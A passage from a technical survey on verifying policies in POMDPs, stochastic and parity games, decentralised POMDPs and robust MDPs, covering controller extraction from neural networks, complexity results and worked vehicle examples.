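Avoid-large is a counterexample, because the gap between the network and its extracted controller grew as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues trained the same imitating network with continuous memory, it matched the original, so the loss came from limiting the memory to ten nodes. The controllers in the single-POMDP table were also limited in advance, to three nodes, so that experiment can't show whether more nodes would have closed the remaining gaps.

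The number of nodes is also less important than what they store. On Maze(10), a five-node controller extracted from the network had a cost of 23, while an eleven-node controller designed by hand had a cost of 100. A network may also fail to learn even a small memory, and extraction can't recover distinctions that the network never learned to keep. None of the 32 training runs by Li and colleagues succeeded on a test that required remembering two or three bits for 100 steps.

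### What the certificate covers

The model checker proves a property of the extracted controller in the given POMDP. Carr and colleagues state in the 2019 paper that this guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the network. The simplest remedy is to deploy the controller and discard the network. The verified value then already includes any loss of performance. Deploying the network instead requires a proof that the two are equivalent, or at least a bound on how much they differ.

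Similar values are not enough for this, because two policies can succeed equally often and fail in different situations. What matters is how often they choose different actions. After a history $h$, let $d(h)$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. We can simulate the two policies together so that they choose the same action with probability $1 - d(h)$. Until their first disagreement they share the same history. If $d(h)$ is at most $\delta$ on average at each step, along the histories the controller produces, then the first disagreement happens at any particular step with probability at most $\delta$, and within $H$ steps with probability at most $H\delta$. For any event $E$ that depends only on those $H$ steps, such as a crash, it follows that

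$$\big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{network}}(E) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{controller}}(E)\big| \le H\delta.$$

Hudák and colleagues simulate runs of up to about 600 steps. At that length, 99 per cent agreement between the policies gives an error bound of 600 × 0.01 = 6, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To transfer a crash probability with an error of at most 0.01, the policies may disagree on no more than one step in 60,000. If $d(h)$ is at most $\delta$ after every history, the average length of the controller's runs can replace $H$. For the two-node vehicle controller, that average is about 1.45 moves. But a bound that holds after every history needs a proof, since sampling only supports statements about averages.

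For the probability of a crash, one can equally well measure disagreement along the network's histories. Runs of a third policy are unsuitable because they may never reach the situations where the two policies differ. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the choice of histories matters more for total costs. An imitator that errs at rate $\varepsilon$ on its own histories incurs at most $uT\varepsilon$ more cost over $T$ steps than the policy it imitates, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost. If the error rate is measured on the original policy's histories, the general bound is $T^2\varepsilon$, because a single mistake can take the imitator into situations it never trained on, where it may err at every step.

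The DAgger algorithm addresses this by running the imitator, recording what the original policy would have done in each situation, and adding those actions to the training data. This would suit controller extraction, since a program can query the network after any history. It would reduce the disagreement between the controller and the network but not prove a bound on it. A bound estimated from samples would hold only with some statistical confidence, and so would any conclusion about the network based on that bound.

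Suppose the vehicle's network started driving fast again after 20 returns to Start. Only about 4 in 10 million runs get that far, so the recorded histories would almost certainly not include this behavior, and it could raise the probability of a crash by at most about 4 in 10 million. The same flaw could be serious on a steep road where the vehicle kept returning to Start. A bound on the mismatch therefore holds only for the POMDP in which it was established.

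### Checking the network directly

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) object that extraction by discretising hidden states scales exponentially with their dimension. This objection applies to methods that divide up each dimension separately, but less to SIG, where the user chooses the number of nodes. They instead keep the network and estimate what share of the possible hidden states would lead to a bad action in a given situation, because they prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard.

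The main difficulty is that most vectors are not hidden states the network can reach. The method therefore trains a classifier to recognise reachable ones, draws vectors at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and tests the network on the rest. On a 4×4 navigation grid, it estimated that 1.42 per cent of reachable hidden states led to a collision, with a stated error of at most 1 percentage point at 99 per cent confidence. Without the classifier, the estimate was 23.87 per cent. An exact method took 223 seconds on this grid and more than 17 minutes on an 8×8 grid, and it did not finish within 45 minutes on a 16×16 grid. Sampling alone took a few hundredths of a second on each grid.

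The method gives equal weight to equal volumes of hidden states, but a running agent may visit some states constantly and others almost never, so these percentages are not crash probabilities. The estimate also relies on the classifier having seen enough of the reachable states during training. On the 16×16 grid, the estimate was 0.79 per cent with a stated error of up to 2.61 percentage points, which is too coarse for a requirement that allows one failure in a thousand. Reducing the sampling error tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

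## How hard is verification against an adversary or among several agents?

The threshold problem takes polynomial time if an agent and its opponent take turns and both see everything, according to a result reported in November 2026. But the problem is undecidable for partially observed games in general. Even when two agents cooperate for a limited number of steps, finding a good plan takes exponential time in the worst case if each agent sees something different.

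### A game against another driver

A simple stochastic game is an MDP in which an opponent chooses the action in some states. The agent tries to reach a target, and the opponent tries to prevent it. The opponent may be an attacker, or it may represent something the designer wants to assume the worst about, such as uncertain transition probabilities.

Suppose a hostile driver follows the vehicle. A move that used to leave the vehicle at Start now takes it to Junction, where the other driver chooses between two actions. "Delay" sends the vehicle back to Start. "Ram" leads to Crash with probability 0.2, but otherwise the vehicle escapes to Goal. Let $x$ be the value at Start and $y$ the value at Junction:

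$$x = \max\{0.80 + 0.15y,\; 0.50 + 0.49y\}, \qquad y = \min\{x,\; 0.8\}.$$

If the other driver rams, $y$ is 0.8. A fast move is then worth $0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.8 = 0.92$ and a slow one 0.892, so the vehicle should drive fast. Delaying would raise the value at Junction to 0.92, so ramming is the other driver's better choice, and the solution is $x = 0.92$ and $y = 0.8$. Driving slowly was better without the other driver, but slow moves lead to Junction 49 per cent of the time and fast moves only 15 per cent.

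### Why neither player needs memory

Both drivers in this solution always take the same action in the same state, and neither could do better with memory or randomness. If the vehicle always drives fast, it reaches Goal with probability at least 0.92, even against a driver whose actions depend on the whole history. The value is 1 at Goal, 0 at Crash, 0.92 at Start and 0.8 at Junction. A fast move from Start leaves the expected value at 0.92. At Junction, the other driver can keep the value at 0.8 or raise it to 0.92, but can't lower it, so the expected value never falls below 0.92. Every run ends in Goal or Crash with probability 1, so the expected value approaches the probability of reaching Goal, which must therefore be at least 0.92. By the same argument, if the other driver always rams, no policy of the vehicle can reach Goal with probability above 0.92.

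This works for any game in which every run is certain to end. If a run can go on forever, a player might preserve the value at every step and still never reach the goal, like the vehicle that kept waiting. Anne Condon, who introduced these games to complexity theory, solved this by giving each step a tiny probability of ending the game, too small to change the answer to the threshold question. The original game also has optimal strategies that use no memory or randomness.

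### Short proofs for both answers

Such a strategy lists one action per state, so it is short enough to serve as a proof. The strategy "always fast" proves that the vehicle can reach Goal with probability above 0.9. Once it is fixed, only the other driver has choices left, and solving the remaining MDP with a linear program gives a lowest probability of 0.92. Similarly, fixing the other driver's strategy as "always ram" and solving the MDP that remains for the vehicle proves that the vehicle can't exceed 0.93.

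The threshold problem is therefore in NP, and also in coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have short, easily checked proofs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) credits this result to Condon's 1992 paper. If the problem were also NP-complete, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. So there is little reason to expect the kind of hardness proof that exists for POMDPs.

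The two strategies together also form a certificate of the exact value. Checking it requires solving two linear programs, however long it took to find the strategies.

### Strategy iteration and value iteration

A single linear program doesn't solve the whole game. The program for MDPs finds the values by minimising them, but at an opponent's state the only constraint is that the value is at most what each action achieves, so minimising could push it too low. *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games* (Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues, 2022) compares three alternatives: strategy iteration, value iteration and quadratic programming, which allows unknowns to be multiplied together.

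Strategy iteration extends policy iteration to games by fixing a strategy for the agent, solving the opponent's MDP, and using the resulting values to switch the agent to better actions where they exist. If the vehicle starts with "always slow", the other driver's best reply is to ram, which gives values of 0.892 at Start and 0.8 at Junction. A fast move would now achieve 0.92, so the vehicle switches, after which no switch helps. The number of rounds is polynomial for a fixed discount factor. In general it can be exponential, because an MDP is a game in which the opponent has no choices, so Fearnley's examples in which Howard's algorithm takes exponentially many rounds also apply here.

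Value iteration needs only a minimum instead of a maximum at the opponent's states, but the upper bounds are harder to fix than in an MDP. In a game with two states, A and B, suppose the agent at A can leave and win with probability 0.6, or move to B. At B, the opponent can let the agent leave and win with probability 0.7, or send it back to A. The opponent always sends it back, so the value is 0.6 at both states. But upper bounds that start from 1 get stuck at 0.7, because $\max\{0.6, 0.7\}$ and $\min\{0.7, 0.7\}$ are both 0.7.

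In an MDP, the algorithm would merge A and B into one state. Here, merging them would let the agent use the exit at B, which the opponent controls. In 2018 Edon Kelmendi and colleagues published a method that instead lowers the upper bound of such a group to that of the best exit the agent controls, 0.6 in the example. The groups depend on the values, so the program has to look for them again as its bounds improve.

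### Parity and mean-payoff games

Suppose a controller must satisfy an LTL formula whatever its environment does. A program can translate the formula into a deterministic automaton and have the controller and environment play on the product, which gives a parity game. *Favorite Theorems* (2024) describes such a game as a walk by Alice and Bob along a directed graph with a number on each vertex. Alice wins if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. (The parity objective for POMDPs used the smallest number, but renumbering the vertices converts between the two.) Checking a formula of the μ-calculus, a logic that expresses properties through repeated updates of sets of states, also amounts to solving a parity game.

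In a mean-payoff game, each vertex carries a payoff, and one player wants a high long-run average while the other wants a low one. We can turn a parity game with $n$ vertices into a mean-payoff game by giving each vertex with number $p$ the payoff $(-n)^p$. When both players play without memory, the walk eventually repeats a loop of at most $n$ vertices, and the largest number on the loop determines the sign of its average. With ten vertices, for example, a single 3 contributes −1,000, and nine 2s contribute only 900. Alice therefore wins the parity game exactly when she can achieve a positive average.

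A mean-payoff game becomes a simple stochastic game in two steps. First, rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Then let the game end after each step with a small probability $1-\gamma$, and if it ends at a vertex with payoff $r$, let the agent win with probability $r$. The probability of winning is then

$$(1-\gamma)(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots),$$

which is close to the long-run average if $\gamma$ is close to 1. For integer payoffs of size at most $W$ before rescaling, $\gamma = 1 - 1/(4n^3W)$ is close enough to decide whether the average is positive. With $n = 10$ and $W = 1{,}000$, the game lasts four million steps on average, but $\gamma$ takes only a few digits to write. Zwick and Paterson, in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, give a polynomial reduction of this kind and an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $W$ itself. That is slow for games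 that come from parity games, because their payoffs are so large.

Parity games may also have random moves. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) converts these without the intermediate games. Gurvich and Miltersen proved in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (2008) that simple stochastic games and mean-payoff games with random moves are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Andersson and Miltersen extended this in 2009 to discounted and parity games with random moves. A fast algorithm for any one of these classes would therefore give one for all of them.

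### From exponential to polynomial time

In 1995 Walter Ludwig found a randomised algorithm for simple stochastic games that takes roughly $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, which is subexponential because the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. In July 2026 Zwick tightened the analysis of a related algorithm in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games*. As late as 2023, Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues described all existing deterministic algorithms as exponential in the worst case in *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*.

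Parity games without random moves had a quasipolynomial algorithm earlier, in 2017. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, by Calude, Jain and colleagues, reduced the running-time bound for a game with $n$ vertices labelled with $m$ different numbers from $n^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ to about $n^{\log m + 6}$. A running time is quasipolynomial if it has the form $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c$. For $n = 1{,}024$, the quasipolynomial $n^{\log n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{308}$.

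The algorithm looks for a loop whose largest number is even. Remembering every vertex visited would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a record of only about $\log n$ entries. The $i$-th entry tracks a chain of $2^i$ visits in which the largest number between each visit and the next was even. When a chain contains more than $n$ visits, some vertex must occur twice, and the walk between the two occurrences is the required loop. Each entry has about $m$ possible values, so there are about $m^{\log n} = n^{\log m}$ possible records. The algorithm then solves an ordinary reachability game whose states pair a vertex with a record.

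On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts giving quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games, with and without random moves, and for games that combine mean-payoff and parity objectives. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, an unreleased OpenAI model produced the manuscripts. That month, Soleymani and Farina (2026) independently proved in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* that simple stochastic games can be solved in quasipolynomial time. They used AI to explore ideas but not to write the paper.

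Their algorithm applies to any update that brings each pair of points closer together, where the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate. For games, the points are lists of state values, and discounting ensures that the value iteration update brings them closer together. The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the true values. In each direction, at least one of the two opposite faces can move inwards by an eighth of the cube's width without excluding the true values, so each round shrinks the width to seven eighths of what it was. Shrinking the width from 1 to one millionth takes 104 rounds, however close the discount factor is to 1.

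The difficult part is choosing the right face. The algorithm splits the coordinates into two halves and solves each half recursively. The results identify the right face only when the solution lies extremely close to one of the faces. The algorithm then combines many of these weak answers by weighted voting, a technique from machine learning called boosting. For $d$ states and discount factor $\gamma$, computing the values to within $\varepsilon$ takes at most

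$$\left(\log \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^{C\log^2 d}$$

steps for some constant $C$.

The independent proof matters because the October release was uneven in quality. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the release's results, and by 10 October three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs. The quasipolynomial bound for simple stochastic games would stand without OpenAI's manuscripts, and the reductions extend it to the other games.

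On 28 November 2026, Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an optimal strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and perfect information means that the players take turns and see every move and outcome. Simple stochastic games meet both conditions, so the result puts their threshold problem in P. It does the same for parity games, mean-payoff games and model checking for the μ-calculus. Kalai's list of new results gives neither an author nor a link for the algorithm.

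Papers written only weeks earlier describe the problem as open. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, from October, states that no polynomial algorithm is known for any of these games. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) proves that knowing all the values doesn't make it easier to find optimal strategies. According to a late note in that paper, this still matters after OpenAI's October result because a quasipolynomial algorithm isn't polynomial. With a polynomial-time algorithm, finding the values and finding optimal strategies are both easy in theory.

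None of these bounds shows that a new algorithm is faster in practice. Soleymani and Farina's bound for simple stochastic games has the form $2^{(\log n)^3}$. Ignoring constants, this falls below Ludwig's $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ only when a game has more than about 600 million states. Older methods may also do well because small changes to a game can remove the worst-case behavior. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms for games without random moves that have small random noise added to their payoffs.

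### When both players move at once

The polynomial-time result doesn't cover games in which the players choose their actions simultaneously. Suppose a drone has to cross a valley, and an attacker can jam its signal once. In each round, the drone flies or stays while the attacker jams or waits. The drone is lost if it flies while the attacker jams. It succeeds if it flies while the attacker waits, or if it stays while the attacker uses up its one jam. If the drone stays and the attacker waits, they play another round.

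If the drone flies with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round, it succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, so the value is 1. But no strategy attains this value. If the drone never flies, it never arrives, and if it flies with positive probability in some round, the attacker can jam in the first such round.

In larger games, near-optimal strategies can require probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponentially many digits, which means such a strategy is no longer a short proof. Whether the value exceeds a threshold is still decidable, because one can write the question as an existential–universal sentence of the form "there are action probabilities for the agent such that, for all action probabilities of the opponent...". The October 2026 results on such sentences place the question in the counting hierarchy. With discounting, Soleymani and Farina's algorithm approximates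 the values in quasipolynomial time.

### Games with hidden information

Every POMDP is a partially observed game in which the opponent has no choices. Because the threshold problem is undecidable for POMDPs, it is also undecidable for partially observed games in general.

What the attacker can see affects how hard it is to verify even a fixed policy with a known controller. If the attacker sees everything, it faces an MDP, and a program can compute the worst case in polynomial time. If the attacker sees only part of the state, it faces a POMDP, and no algorithm can decide in general whether some attack succeeds with probability above a given threshold.

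An inspector can avoid this by assuming that the attacker sees the full state. Extra information never hurts an attacker, so the result is a valid upper bound on the risk, but it can be far too pessimistic. For example, an attacker with one guess at a random four-digit code succeeds with probability 0.0001, but the bound is 1 because an attacker who sees the full state sees the code.

Questions that remain decidable can become computationally harder. Deciding whether a policy reaches its target with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete for POMDPs. Nathalie Bertrand, Blaise Genest and Hugo Gimbert proved in 2009 that it is 2EXPTIME-complete in games where both players have limited information. A player may have to track both the possible states and what the other player considers possible. Three states give seven supports, which are non-empty sets of possible states. They also give 12 pairs of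 a state and a support that contains it, and so 4,095 non-empty sets of such pairs.

### Agents that cannot share what they see

Cooperating agents are easy to model as a single agent that chooses all their actions together if they all see the full state or can share every observation at once. However, the number of joint actions can be large, and ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million. In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), the agents share a goal, but each must act on only its own observations.

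Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that the threshold problem for two such agents is NEXP-complete, even when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP, which lies between EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME, contains the problems whose yes-answers have exponential-length proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The same finite-horizon problem for a single agent is PSPACE-complete.

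A tiling puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle specifies which types of tile may lie next to each other and which type must lie in one corner. Deciding whether tiles can fill a $2^k \times 2^k$ grid under these rules is NEXP-complete. In the Dec-POMDP version, the environment picks a random square for each of two agents and reveals its coordinates to that agent one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile. If both agents have the same square, they must name the same tile. If their squares are neighbours, the two tiles must be allowed next to each other. An agent whose square is the special corner must name the required tile. In all other cases the agents win automatically.

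The agents can win with probability 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Neither knows the other's square, so each has to choose a tile for every square in advance, and the two plans must describe the same valid tiling. If the agents could talk, they would only need two tiles that suit their two squares, even if the whole grid had no valid tiling. For $k = 10$, each plan covers more than a million squares, but the environment needs only a few hundred states because it can compare the coordinates bit by bit as it reveals them instead of storing them.

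Like EXPTIME-hardness, NEXP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* points out that it also rules out any efficient translation into a POMDP of polynomial size, unless PSPACE, EXPTIME and NEXP are all equal. Exact translations exist, but they introduce an imaginary coordinator who tells each agent how to respond to every private history it might have. After ten binary observations there are 1,024 such histories, so with two actions the coordinator has $2^{1024}$ possible instructions for each agent.

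Adding an opponent can make the problem undecidable even when nothing is random. Gary Peterson and John Reif showed in 1979 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a team can force a win when its members have different information and the game has no time limit.

Checking a given set of finite-state controllers remains much easier, because the controllers and the environment together again form a Markov chain. For two agents, this check takes polynomial time. But the chain grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, ten robots with five memory nodes each have almost ten million combinations of nodes for every state of the environment.

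## What changes when transition probabilities are uncertain?

So far every transition probability has been an exact number, but engineers estimate these probabilities from a limited number of trials, and some depend on design decisions not yet made. If each uncertain probability can vary independently, checking a fixed policy still takes polynomial time, and finding the best policy amounts to solving a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities. If the uncertain probabilities depend on one another, even checking a fixed policy takes more than polynomial time unless P = NP.

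### Intervals, uncertainty sets and parameters

An interval MDP gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. Suppose the vehicle's slow moves still lead to Goal with probability 0.5, but the engineer knows only that they lead to Crash with probability between 0.01 and 0.05. The vehicle then stays at Start with probability between 0.45 and 0.49. In the worst case, "always slow" reaches Goal with probability $0.5/0.55 \approx 0.909$. "Always fast" still achieves 0.941, so it is now the robust choice, but this is below the required 0.95 and no policy can be certified. "Always slow" would meet the requirement again if the engineer could lower the upper bound on its crash probability from 0.05 to 0.026.

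Such intervals usually come from data. Suppose 3 per cent of the recorded slow moves ended in a crash. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, about 4,600 recorded moves are enough to give 95 per cent confidence that the true probability is within 2 percentage points of this figure. Sharper methods need only a few hundred. If a model has 1,000 such probabilities and all the intervals must be right at once, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 13,000 moves for each. Any certificate based on the intervals then also holds with 95 per cent confidence.

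A robust MDP is more general, giving each state $v$ and action $a$ an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(v,a)$ of possible distributions over the next state. An $L_\infty$ set lets each probability differ from its estimate by at most a fixed amount, while an $L_1$ set limits the sum of the absolute differences. A Wasserstein set also accounts for how far probability moves, so shifting it to a neighbouring position uses less of the allowance than shifting it across the map. All three sets are polytopes, so linear inequalities can describe them.

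In a parametric MDP, the transition probabilities are formulas containing parameters. A slow move could lead to Crash with probability $c$ and back to Start with probability $0.5 - c$, and the same $c$ could appear in many other states. Some parameters are design choices, such as how often a controller retries a failed transmission. Others are unknown physical quantities, such as the failure rate of a sensor that the robot uses everywhere.

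### The robust Bellman equation

Researchers call the imaginary opponent who picks the uncertain probabilities "nature". An uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if nature picks a distribution for each state and action independently of all the others. The highest discounted reward that the agent can guarantee then satisfies the robust Bellman equation

$$V(v) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(v,a)} \Big[ r(v,a) + \gamma \sum_{v'} p(v')\,V(v') \Big].$$

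For reachability, the rewards are 0, $\gamma$ is 1, target states have value 1, and the right solution is the smallest one. For the vehicle at Start, this gives

$$x = \max\Big\{0.80 + 0.15x,\; \min_{0.01 \le c \le 0.05} \big(0.50 + (0.50 - c)x\big)\Big\}.$$

Since $x$ is positive, the minimum is at $c = 0.05$, and the solution is $x \approx 0.941$.

Each minimum concerns a single state and action, so a program can solve many small problems instead of one large one. When the uncertain probabilities are given as intervals, it can solve each problem by sorting the outcomes from worst to best. Suppose each probability for a slow move has an error of up to 0.02, so that Goal is between 0.48 and 0.52, Crash between 0.01 and 0.05, and Start between 0.45 and 0.49. The program first assigns every outcome its lower bound, for a total of 0.94, then distributes the remaining 0.06 starting with the worst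 outcome. It adds 0.04 to Crash, which reaches its upper bound, and 0.02 to Start, leaving Goal at 0.48. The worst case for "always slow" is now $0.48/0.53 \approx 0.906$.

Under rectangularity, nature also has an optimal reply that picks the same distribution on every visit, so the worst case is the same whether the crash probability is an unknown constant or changes from move to move.

### Polynomial-time algorithms for a fixed discount factor

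As in the game against the other driver, fixing the policy leaves an MDP, in which nature now minimises the reward. Nature can choose from infinitely many distributions, which lead to infinitely many constraints. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) uses linear programming duality to replace these with a few constraints, so a program can compute a policy's worst-case discounted reward in polynomial time. Since some optimal policy takes one fixed action per state, the threshold problem is in NP.

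A "no" answer also has a short proof. In the vehicle example, fixing the crash probability of slow moves at 0.05 gives an ordinary MDP, and a linear program confirms that no policy for it reaches Goal with probability above 0.941. Checking this one model is therefore enough to confirm that a 0.95 certificate is impossible.

Robust policy iteration is strategy iteration with nature as the opponent. If it starts with "always slow", the worst-case transition probabilities give a value of 0.909. One fast move followed by slow ones would achieve $0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.909 \approx 0.936$, so the algorithm switches to "always fast", which has value 0.941. One slow move followed by fast ones would achieve only 0.924 in the worst case, so the algorithm stops.

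*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for $L_\infty$ sets if the discount factor is fixed. A 2021 paper had claimed a polynomial bound, but the theorem about games it relied on didn't cover this case. The new proof tracks how nature shifts probability between outcomes from one round to the next. It uses a lemma about the leading binary digits of sums formed by adding and subtracting numbers from a finite set. Shortly after the team proved a version of this lemma, Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini, independently found a stronger one.

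Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extend the result to general intervals, weighted $L_1$ sets and Wasserstein sets. With $S$ states and $A$ pairs of a state and an action, their bound on the number of arithmetic operations is of order

$$(A - S + 1)\big[(1+G)(S^3 + C_{\text{in}}) + C_{\text{out}}\big].$$

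Here the number of rounds needed to find the worst-case transition probabilities for one policy depends on $G$. Each round solves a system of linear equations, which takes $S^3$ time, and finds the worst distribution for the chosen action in every state, which takes $C_{\text{in}}$ time. Improving the policy requires finding the worst distribution for all $A$ state-action pairs, which takes $C_{\text{out}}$ time.

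The same paper shows that a single linear program can represent a robust MDP exactly. The usual linear program for MDPs fails here, as it does for games, because each constraint contains a minimum. This can make the feasible region nonconvex, and linear inequalities can't describe a nonconvex region. Zhong and Ye instead encode the successive steps of robust policy iteration as variables and constraints. For a fixed discount factor, the number of steps is small enough to keep the program's size polynomial.

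They also show that every linear program can be turned into a robust MDP whose uncertainty sets are polytopes. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all such robust MDPs would therefore have solved Smale's ninth problem, which was still open when they wrote the paper in October 2026. The strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs that Huiberts discusses appeared a month later. Applied to Zhong and Ye's program, it solves all these robust MDPs in strongly polynomial time, again for a fixed discount factor.

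### Robust MDPs are games

The close resemblance to the hostile driver has a formal basis. In October 2026, Latha and colleagues proved that robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets are rectangular polytopes are equivalent to turn-based stochastic games. To turn a robust MDP into a game, they split each step in two. The agent picks an action, then the opponent picks a corner of the uncertainty set. For a slow move, the corners are the distributions with crash probabilities 0.01 and 0.05. The opponent can produce any value in between by randomising, such as 0.02 by choosing 0.01 three times out of four and 0.05 otherwise.

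In the other direction, each opponent state becomes a state where the agent has only one action and nature chooses the outcome. At Junction, the uncertainty set would contain every mixture of "delay" and "ram".

Both translations preserve the probability distribution of the reward, up to a constant factor, so they also cover requirements that depend on more than the average. The game takes two steps for every step of the robust MDP, so a discount factor of $\gamma$ becomes $\sqrt{\gamma}$ in the game (0.81 becomes 0.9, for example). The general construction requires $\gamma$ to be the square of a rational number.

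If the input lists the corners of every uncertainty set, the game has polynomial size, so the polynomial-time algorithm for games that Kalai reported in November 2026 also decides the threshold problem for these robust MDPs. This holds for reachability, long-run average reward and, with the restriction on $\gamma$, discounted reward, even if $\gamma$ is part of the input.

Engineers usually describe uncertainty sets by inequalities instead, and translating them into a game can then make the model exponentially larger. Suppose an action has 30 equally likely outcomes, and each probability may be off by the same small amount. Sixty inequalities describe this set, but it has about 155 million corners, because each corner puts half of the probabilities at their upper bound and half at their lower bound. The polynomial bound for games is therefore not useful for such a model.

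The algorithm of Soleymani and Farina doesn't need the corners. It works for any update that brings points closer together in the sense described earlier, as the discounted robust Bellman update does. Computing this update requires solving one small linear program for each state and action. The exact value has only polynomially many digits, so a sufficiently close approximation settles the threshold problem. For sets given by inequalities, the problem therefore takes at most quasipolynomial time, however close the discount factor is to 1.

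Several 2026 papers also derive hardness results from games. Suilen and Pérez show that a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs would give one for parity games, and Latha and colleagues show the same for simple stochastic games. Zhong and Ye prove that a polynomial-size linear program that works for every discount factor would also solve parity games in polynomial time. The papers all presented these reductions as barriers because no polynomial-time algorithm for the games was known. One has since been reported, so the reductions are no longer a reason to think that robust MDPs are hard.

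The equivalence extends to partial observation, where reachability thresholds are undecidable for robust POMDPs because they already are for ordinary ones.

### Requirements on runs without end

*Quantitative Analysis of $\omega$-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies the parity objectives that LTL formulas translate into. It proves that both the agent and nature have optimal policies without memory or randomness, once the automaton for the formula is part of the model. For a fixed policy, a polynomial-time algorithm computes the worst case. It finds the end components in which nature can trap the run and violate the requirement, then computes the highest probability with which nature can make the run enter one of them.

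The second step uses a linear program that treats probability as a flow. For "always slow", let $n$ be the expected number of moves from Start, and let $f_G$, $f_C$ and $f_S$ be the expected numbers that lead to Goal, Crash and back to Start. Then

$$n = 1 + f_S, \qquad f_G + f_C + f_S = n, \qquad f_G = 0.5n, \qquad 0.01n \le f_C \le 0.05n.$$

The crash probability $f_C/n$ isn't linear in the unknowns, but multiplying its bounds by $n$ gives linear constraints. The smallest possible $f_G$ is still 0.909, with $n \approx 1.82$.

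The paper finds the best policy with a form of policy iteration that always terminates with the exact value. On two benchmarks where the number of possible outcomes per action grows with the model, this method scaled much better than the translation into a game. The translation was faster on Frozen Lake, a grid problem in which each action has only a few outcomes.

Intervals that include 0 matter a great deal when runs never end. Suppose the vehicle makes repeated deliveries, and an engineer has recorded 1,000 slow moves without a crash. With 95 per cent confidence, the probability of a crash on each slow move is between 0 and 0.003. As the earlier delivery example showed, the vehicle can deliver forever only if this probability is exactly 0. The robust probability of delivering forever is therefore 0, and more data of this kind can't change that. The engineer has to rule out a crash by some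 other argument or settle for a requirement with a time limit.

### When nature's choices are linked

Suppose a robot has to take the left or the right passage, and exactly one is open. The left one is open with probability $y$, which may be anything between 0.2 and 0.8, and the right one with probability $1-y$. Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, $y$ may differ between the two actions, so in the worst case each passage has a probability of 0.2. If $y$ has to be the same for both actions and is fixed before the robot moves, the robot can toss a coin and succeed with probability $0.5y + 0.5(1-y) = 0.5$.

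This second model is $s$-rectangular, so nature's choices are independent between states but may be linked between the actions in one state. Optimal policies may now have to randomise, and their values can be irrational. Let $y$ range from 0 to 1, and suppose the robot ends up back at the start half the time even after getting through the right passage. The best policy then chooses left with a probability equal to its value $x$, which satisfies $x = (1-x)(1+x)/2$, so $x = \sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.414$. Zhong and Ye prove that values can also be irrational when rewards are discounted. A linear program with rational coefficients cannot produce such a value exactly, because its solutions are rational.

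Suilen and Pérez show that the threshold problem for $s$-rectangular polytopes is in PSPACE by writing it as an existential–universal sentence about the agent's and nature's probabilities. The result on such sentences in the *OpenAI Math Collection* lowers this bound to the counting hierarchy. Checking a fixed memoryless policy still takes polynomial time, because nature chooses independently in each state.

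If nature's choices may be linked between states, finding the worst case becomes NP-hard even for a fixed policy. The earlier construction from 3-SAT shows this if nature chooses the assignment instead of the agent. For each variable $x_i$, nature picks a number $y_i$ between 0 and 1, which stays the same throughout the Markov chain. The chain draws one clause at random and goes through its three literals, crashing with probability $y_i$ at $x_i$ and $1-y_i$ at "not $x_i$". If it gets past all three, it reaches Goal.

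If every $y_i$ is 0 or 1, the crash probability is the fraction of clauses satisfied. Values between 0 and 1 again give an average of these fractions over assignments. Nature can therefore make a crash certain exactly when the formula is satisfiable. With rectangular uncertainty, deciding whether nature can do this would be trivial, because nature could treat $x_i$ as true in one clause and false in the next.

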